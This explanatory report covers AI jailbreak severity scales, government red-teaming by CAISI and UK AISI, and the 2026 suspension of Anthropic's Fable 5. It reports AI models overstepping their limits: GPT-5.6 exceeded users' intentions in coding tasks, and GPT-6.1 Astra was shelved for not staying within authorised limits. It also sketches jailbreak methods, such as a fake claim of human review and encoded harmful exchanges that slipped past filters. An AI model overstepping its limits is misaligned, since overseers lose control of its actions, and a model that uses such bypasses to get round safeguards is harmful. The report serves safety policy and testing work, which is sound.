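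Anthropic also explained why some successful jailbreaks do little harm. As a safety margin, it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably innocent. A minor jailbreak gets only these borderline requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually considers it low to moderate severity. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviours.

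A few days later Anthropic published an early draft of the full scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures:

| Measure | What it asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
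| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Success on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

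Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, whereas ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score because the attacker must still know which answers to trust.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise the assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level:

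| Level | Severity |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one especially dangerous result, because no fix is likely soon, or because combining the jailbreak with another open finding makes it much worse. Since the level can't be lowered after scoring, a company that wanted a lower rating would have to argue for lower scores at the start. The most effective argument would be for a capability gain score of zero.

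Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic gave a rating of CJS-4, the top of the scale, to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. It gave CJS-0, the bottom, to a prompt that produces an attack found in common tutorials.

Anthropic's other main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score zero. The severity of a jailbreak can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if the model stays the same.

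Anthropic said it would use the scale to calibrate its responses, but its June announcement specified a response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. The company promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as the severity was confirmed, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It did not set a deadline for a complete fix or say who would confirm the severity.

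*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), offers a fuller range of responses. As the risk rises, the government's options go from a patch for one jailbreak, to broader changes to safeguards, to access for verified users only, to an end to public access. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before judging its severity. These tests would give the agencies their own evidence on whether the capability was already available.

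### A narrow finding and a universal one

Two hypothetical findings show how the CJS scale works. In one, a tester gets a model to find one known flaw in one program. In the other, the same technique gets a model to help with almost any kind of cyberattack.

| | Narrow finding | Universal finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because free scanners find the same flaw | High, because the output matches expert work |
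| Breadth | One vulnerability | Many types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | A skilled user needs many attempts | A beginner succeeds on the first attempt |
| Discoverability | Only the tester knows the technique | The technique is public |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

A developer could reasonably deal with the narrow finding in a routine update, but the universal one would call for immediate action and possibly limits on access until a fix worked.

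Small changes to the facts could reverse these ratings. Suppose the narrow jailbreak instead revealed an unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of servers. It would still score zero for breadth, but its capability gain would be high, and assessors could raise the final level because of the damage the flaw might do. Now suppose the universal jailbreak worked only on an old, weak model that gave attackers nothing they couldn't find with a web search. Its capability gain would be zero, and so would its CJS level. "Universal" in a test report therefore describes how widely a jailbreak works, and officials still need to ask what attackers would gain from it.

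They also need to know how the testers define the word. A technique that succeeded on 70% of the harmful requests in an area would not meet FAR.AI's definition but could still be very dangerous. CNAS distinguishes jailbreaks that work on one request, on many requests in one field, and on many requests across several fields, rather than using a single cut-off. It also considers whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. The CJS scale does not score this separately.

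### Criticism and revision since July 2026

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* called the four measures a solid foundation but objected that they ignore where the model is used. The same jailbreak could make a customer service chatbot misbehave or give an attacker control of an AI agent with access to a company's critical systems. The US government had already stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for its agencies, partly because a score that rates a flaw in isolation does not show whether anyone is exploiting it. A regulator that tied release decisions directly to CJS levels could make the same mistake.

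The newsletter also questioned whether the public would trust a scale maintained by the companies it covers, and suggested moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, so they have an interest in that outcome. The concern is still reasonable, because a low rating can spare a company a costly delay.

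The work has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic. The Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework with nearly the same four measures, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Assessors score each measure from zero to three. They group capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood, then combine severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical.

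In the Forum's version, capability gain limits how much the other scores can change the result. This appears to address a weakness in Anthropic's version, which simply adds the scores, so a jailbreak that gave attackers little could still receive points for being easy and public. The top score for capability gain goes to a jailbreak that makes the model about as capable in a cyberattack as it would be without safeguards. Developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

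The Forum kept the moving baseline, so as widely available models become more dangerous, a jailbreak has to unlock more before it counts as severe. A jailbreak that scores zero in 2028 might have scored much higher in 2026. That suits a company deciding which weakness to fix first, but the rising bar is a problem for a government, which could guard against it by keeping a fixed threshold alongside the rating. The Forum invited comments on its framework until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

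## What follows a finding when the government cannot block a release

A severity rating helps a developer decide which problem to fix first, but it does not determine what happens to the launch. Under the voluntary arrangements in the United Kingdom and the United States, the developer decides that. UK AISI and CAISI can report a finding, suggest a remedy and offer to test again, but neither can stop a company from releasing its model.

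### The range of responses

The table lists a developer's options, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | Who decides | What makes the developer comply |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and describe the finding in the system card | The developer, which writes the card | Testers may publish the finding themselves |
| Fix the problem before launch | The developer | Its own safety policy, and the harm and bad publicity that misuse would cause |
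| Fix the problem and have it retested | The developer, if the testers have time | Its own safety policy, and the value of outside confirmation |
| Launch with extra monitoring or further tests | The developer, sometimes after talks with the testers | Its public promises, which later tests can check |
| Release the model in stages | The developer, sometimes at a government's request | Its own safety policy, or the wish to keep officials' goodwill and avoid a formal order |
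| Delay the launch | The developer, sometimes at a government's request | The same pressures as for a staged release |
| Do not release the model | The developer | Its own safety policy |

Developers often combine these responses. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI fixed some weaknesses in GPT-5.6, let testers attack the improved system, described the remaining ones in the system card, monitored users and released the model in stages.

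The developer weighs a government finding as evidence when it decides whether to launch. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report about the model's safeguards. The company then decided that the safeguards were good enough for general release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so it tries to make finding them take more time and resources. A newly discovered jailbreak therefore doesn't automatically stop a launch.

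### What developers fixed in 2025

The most detailed accounts of fixes date from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two institutes.

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The two teams met about once a week while UK AISI attacked prototypes and OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let the testers read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks conversations. These steps helped the testers find weaknesses that a real attacker would have struggled to reach.

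In response to the institute's reports, OpenAI's engineers changed the product in some cases. In others, they corrected how the company enforced its policies or retrained its classifiers, the filters that recognise dangerous content.

According to OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, the government testers began their pre-launch work with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds, they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but it had not yet shared the updated system with the testers when it published the card. The testers had therefore retested the safeguards several times, but not in their final form.

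OpenAI did not publish how long each of these fixes took, but it reported that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and their attempts set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account.

CAISI's best-known finding from that summer was a pair of flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. CAISI probably found them after the launch. It had early access to the product and used that access to learn how the system worked, but OpenAI wrote that the team later attacked the released version. The fastest documented fix is therefore weak evidence about what happens before a release. OpenAI also did not mention a retest.

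CAISI's testers at first thought other protections in the product would make these flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they found that an attacker could exploit the flaws by combining them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. If the test had ended sooner, they might have recorded the flaws as harmless.

Anthropic's experience was similar. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. In one attack, the testers got past a filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched that weakness. Another attack, a universal jailbreak, encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. A patch would have stopped only that technique, so the company redesigned the safeguards to address the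 whole class of attack.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives no repair times. The company wrote that testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment but did not identify which they found before, so outsiders can't count the fixes it made before launch. It kept giving the testers newer versions of the filters, so they probably retested the repairs, but it did not publish a result for each one.

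### Launches with findings still open

By the end of 2025, developers normally launched AI systems with known weaknesses. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that UK AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, and that the level of protection varied between companies.

Two of OpenAI's major releases in 2026 followed this pattern. UK AISI could not verify the final fix for the universal jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5, and OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card in April 2026. Outside red-teamers had confirmed serious cyber jailbreaks in separate campaigns, and the final version blocked all of them. This was some evidence that the safeguards worked, but it did not show whether UK AISI's jailbreak still worked.

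UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests. Its testers often needed only hours to develop one. Some of the jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and they did not appear to make the model worse at hacking. As with the 2025 tests, the institute had information that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the filters.

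OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI included that warning in the system card, promised more testing and released the model to the public on 9 July 2026.

OpenAI's own tests help explain how a developer can fix every reported jailbreak and still expect more. The company used a lot of computing power to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With nothing blocking it, the model completed 83% of the tasks. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10%, and after OpenAI added protections, the rate fell to zero. The retest showed that the fix worked against that jailbreak, but a different one might exploit a weakness that the new protections do not cover.

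After launch, OpenAI also kept monitoring the model and running automated attacks on it. Staff can review, restrict or ban suspicious accounts. These measures matter more when a company launches with an unresolved finding, because it expects somebody to find another way past the safeguards. OpenAI sets them in its own policies, and UK AISI has no power to impose them.

### Who asked for the staged releases of 2026

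In April 2026, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, with selected partners but not the public, according to a later report in The Information. Anthropic appears to have made that decision itself. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the White House's June request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

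UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities. Mythos's developer kept the whole model from the public, but GPT-5.5 was already generally available, as Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April. OpenAI restricted only some uses, reserving the riskiest cyber ones for verified customers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that the institute's results did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model, so the two companies' choices were closer than they seem.

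The government and the company both had a part in the decision on GPT-5.6. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the offices stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. The request did not depend on a failed test. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, which suggests their review was still under way.

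On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives a milder account, saying that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government.

OpenAI wrote that it was releasing the model in stages partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It had shown the model to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the launch. According to Axios, it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the first group to about 20. The company complied but objected to this kind of access process as a long-term default.

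CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a general release, and the company launched the model two days later, after a restricted period of 13 days. A White House official disputed the description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

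OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Fortune (2026) reported that the talks involved Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) did not specify the changes, so it is unclear whether they fixed a problem CAISI had found or mainly concerned who could use the model.

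Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. Companies also limit early access when they are short of computing power or want feedback from a few customers, so the restriction alone does not establish that a government asked for it, or even that safety was the reason.

### A delay and a cancelled launch that began with company tests

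OpenAI's own tests led to stronger action on two later models. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

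OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company still launched it on 3 September, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use the strongest cyber features, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era"* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the early access was meant to give businesses time to deal with vulnerabilities.

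Under OpenAI's policy, crossing the highest capability level led to a delay, better safeguards and a staged release rather than a ban.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving the public release it had planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in late September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Such a model may cause harm without any malicious user, which makes this problem different from a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard. Limiting access to trusted customers would do little to solve it, since the model could exceed its instructions while working for them too.

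OpenAI had responded more mildly to an earlier problem of this kind. It disclosed in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely, and it released the model. OpenAI therefore appears to have considered how often or how seriously a model overstepped, rather than cancelling a launch over every instance.

The most severe response among these cases, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, followed the company's own tests. A developer can act quickly on its own results because it has full access to the model and does not have to convince outsiders that the problem is real. It can also reverse its decision without explaining why.

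### What the CAISI agreements say about findings

CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). CAISI planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements", Tech Monitor reported. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

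On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This brought the number of participating laboratories to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, described the main terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before and after release, and in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from elsewhere in government may take part.

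NIST announced no deadline for a test, no result that would block a launch and no duty to act on a finding. It came closest to naming a consequence when it said that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". It also said that CAISI had drafted them to be flexible, so that it could respond quickly to advances in AI. That flexibility helps testers, but it doesn't answer the question developers asked in 2024 about the consequences of a finding.

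The agreements also may not cover the officials with the most influence over a release. Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, but the request to restrict GPT-5.6 came from two White House offices. A company could satisfy CAISI's testers and still receive a request from another part of the government.

### How much the published cases can prove

The accounts of 2025 are good evidence that government testing can improve a model's safeguards. The companies described specific weaknesses and repairs. NIST also wrote that CAISI's work had led to "concrete security improvements", and the UK AI Security Institute welcomed the companies' posts and directed readers to them.

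They are much weaker evidence of how often developers follow advice. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. Only a handful of these tests have a public account of what the testers found and what the developer did about it, and the companies wrote most of those accounts.

The unreported cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because a company has more reason to publicise a problem it fixed than a warning it ignored. The institutes, which depend on companies for access, may also stay silent. If a developer had refused to fix a serious weakness, the public might not have heard about it.

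Leaving some results unpublished may do no harm. Many tests probably found nothing that called for a change, and details of an unfixed weakness could help attackers. The institutes could still publish each year how many serious findings they reported, how many the developers fixed before launch, and how many of those fixes passed a retest. These figures would show how often developers act on findings without exposing any particular weakness.

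### Whether a voluntary request is really voluntary

*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* argues that developers have less freedom than the written arrangements suggest, using GPT-5.6 as its example. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary process for sharing models with the government, but OpenAI executives said it did not exist yet. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 launch, an export control directive had led Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline. A company that received a White House request at that moment had reason to fear that refusing would bring an order against it. The article concludes that cooperation in those circumstances "doesn't seem all that voluntary".

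The administration replies that the executive order bars any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. OpenAI also described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had a commercial reason to cooperate because it believed a short restricted period was the surest way to reach general release within weeks.

OpenAI had no legal duty to accept the limits, but it may still have judged that refusing them was too risky. It believed that cooperating was the quickest way to a full launch, which makes most sense if it expected the government to cause trouble if it refused.

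The strength of such pressure depends on what else a government can do. In the same weeks that OpenAI accepted the White House's limits on its customers, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of tests on the same model. OpenAI launched the model while the institute still expected to find more. The comparison is imperfect, because UK AISI may never have asked for a delay. But the US government had just used export controls against a competitor when it made its request, whereas UK AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation even to test the model.

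## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Two weeks before OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. No government had used export controls on an AI model in this way before, so the government and the company worked out most of the procedure as they went along.

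### From the launch to the reinstatement

Anthropic expected people to attack Fable 5's safeguards. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

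Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards, and a small number of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relayed reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with senior officials. Fears about unauthorised Chinese access reportedly also contributed to the decision to suspend the models. War on the Rocks describes a 24-hour scramble before the order.

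Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. Anthropic disabled both models within hours and kept its older models running.

Talks began at once, and Freifeld reported for Reuters on 15 June that Anthropic's technical staff had been meeting officials almost daily. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick questions on 18 June. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government.

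On 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed the order, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. A second letter allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, starting with its own products. On 30 June it was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access after the licence requirement ended. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s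 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### How a limit on foreign users became a shutdown

Export controls usually apply to goods that leave the country, such as computer chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which also cover technical knowledge. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the rules treat the release as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

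BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter is private and takes effect without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular customers in China.

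The letter to Anthropic covered far more people. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any other country, or to a "foreign person" anywhere. That term generally covers companies incorporated abroad and people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

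Suppose a French engineer on a temporary visa used Fable 5 from an office in Chicago. Under the government's interpretation, Anthropic would be exporting the model to France each time it answered her, while an American colleague in the same office could use it freely. Anthropic might be able to tell that both were in Chicago, but it would also need to know their citizenship and immigration status. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, and the order gave it no time to build one.

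Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that restricting such employees' access could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter lifted that restriction for Mythos 5, but only after two weeks.

### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

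The military-intelligence rule concerns specific countries, but the order also applied to Canadian and Japanese users. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But it knows of no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

In their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), the House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said "is informed" letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary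 licence applications. That explains why BIS could send its letter quickly, but it does not fully answer the House members' question about the separate power over emerging technologies.

Lawyers also questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

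Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to a model should not count as a controlled release just because a competitor can copy some of the model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. The essay compares this with how export regulations treat ordinary software. Releasing human-readable source code to a foreigner counts as an export, but releasing the machine-readable version does not, even though an expert can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code.

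The government can reasonably reply that distillation does happen and that Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of it. Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop or use cyberattack tools. But he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter, which applied to the models themselves and not to particular answers. The courts might still have sided with the government. In a law review article published before the dispute, Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports.

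Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, an account from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. So no court ruled on whether the government has this power.

Anthropic received very little procedural protection. BIS does not have to warn a company before sending an "is informed" letter. Lutnick named the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, but he did not explain why he thought it existed. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

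In principle, the company could apply for a licence, persuade Commerce to change the order, or go to court. The House members had to ask what criteria and timetable applied to a licence or a reversal, and which official would decide. On 3 August, more than a month after the controls ended, five senators asked the administration what standard applies to emergency action, what notice a company gets, whether it can submit technical evidence, and how it can appeal (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

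### Two readings of Amazon's report

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous this was.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. In this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement on the evening of 12 June, and it called the order a misunderstanding. The House members asked Lutnick whether the government had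 given the company a chance to fix the problem first. The answer matters because an order is easier to defend if it follows a refusal than if it comes without warning.

Kessler later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a representative asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler said this work belonged to CAISI.

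Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its first statement, the company described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known, and did not mention the code for exploiting one of them. It disclosed that code on 30 June, along with its own test results. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. It concluded that the jailbreak had given Amazon's researchers access only to routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked as a precaution.

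Some outside experts agreed. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and said Amazon's team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI". The open letter's signatories also argued that other models could do the same work.

*The Once and Future Fable 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view, arguing that anyone who got Fable 5 to answer security questions had defeated its safeguards, because Anthropic had meant it to refuse even harmless-looking ones. It also casts doubt on the comparison with weaker models, which may recognise a flaw when shown the right piece of code but be unable to search a whole program without raising many false alarms.

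Suppose a program has 1,000 files and one of them contains a serious flaw. Two models both recognise the flaw when shown that file, but the weaker model also wrongly flags 10% of the other files, and the stronger one 1%. An attacker would have to check about 100 false leads with the weaker model and about 10 with the stronger one. A test that used only the flawed file would make the two models look equal.

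Anthropic's tests are therefore good evidence that other models could already produce the specific results in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else an attacker could have done with the same jailbreak. The company said the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product while trying to get it back on the market.

CAISI could have offered a more independent opinion, but this account of its view comes from Anthropic, which said CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it seems to conflict with Kessler's suggestion that CAISI's work supported the order. Both accounts could still be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and have one gap that officials consider too dangerous to leave open.

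Some critics suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk earlier that year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which R Street considered inconsistent with a real national security concern. These facts give some reason for suspicion, but Amazon's warning was about Anthropic's model, and two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 too.

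### What ended the suspension

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique more than 99% of the time. In the few cases that get through, the model may provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

CyberScoop gave the block rate as 99.9% rather than 99%, a difference that matters when someone tries repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once at a 99% block rate, compared with about 10% at 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might catch a person who kept trying. Both block rates apply only to this technique, not to jailbreaks in general.

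The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a rate for these false alarms, but said it would try to reduce them. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found for Amazon. If so, the classifier probably reassured the government more than it hindered attackers.

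Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

- **Access.** Government testers would get earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff would work alongside them.
- **Information sharing.** The company would quickly investigate serious jailbreaks, notify officials and let them test the new safeguards. It would also share its threat reports before publication.
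- **Research.** Anthropic would set up teams to work on shared priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** It would work with the government and other developers on voluntary security and testing standards for the whole industry.

These commitments partly continued work Anthropic was already doing. None of them specifies how many days of access testers would get or what would happen to a release if the testers found a problem.

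It is less clear which of these steps the government required. Lutnick confirmed part of the arrangement in his letter of 26 June, which the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for the trusted partners, and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

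The quoted passages do not mention the classifier, a required block rate or the four commitments. Anthropic described all of these as steps it had chosen to take. The classifier very likely mattered, since the government helped with it and CAISI tested it, but the public record does not show that a 99% block rate was a condition of reinstatement. The senators complained that the two sides had negotiated the whole resolution out of public view.

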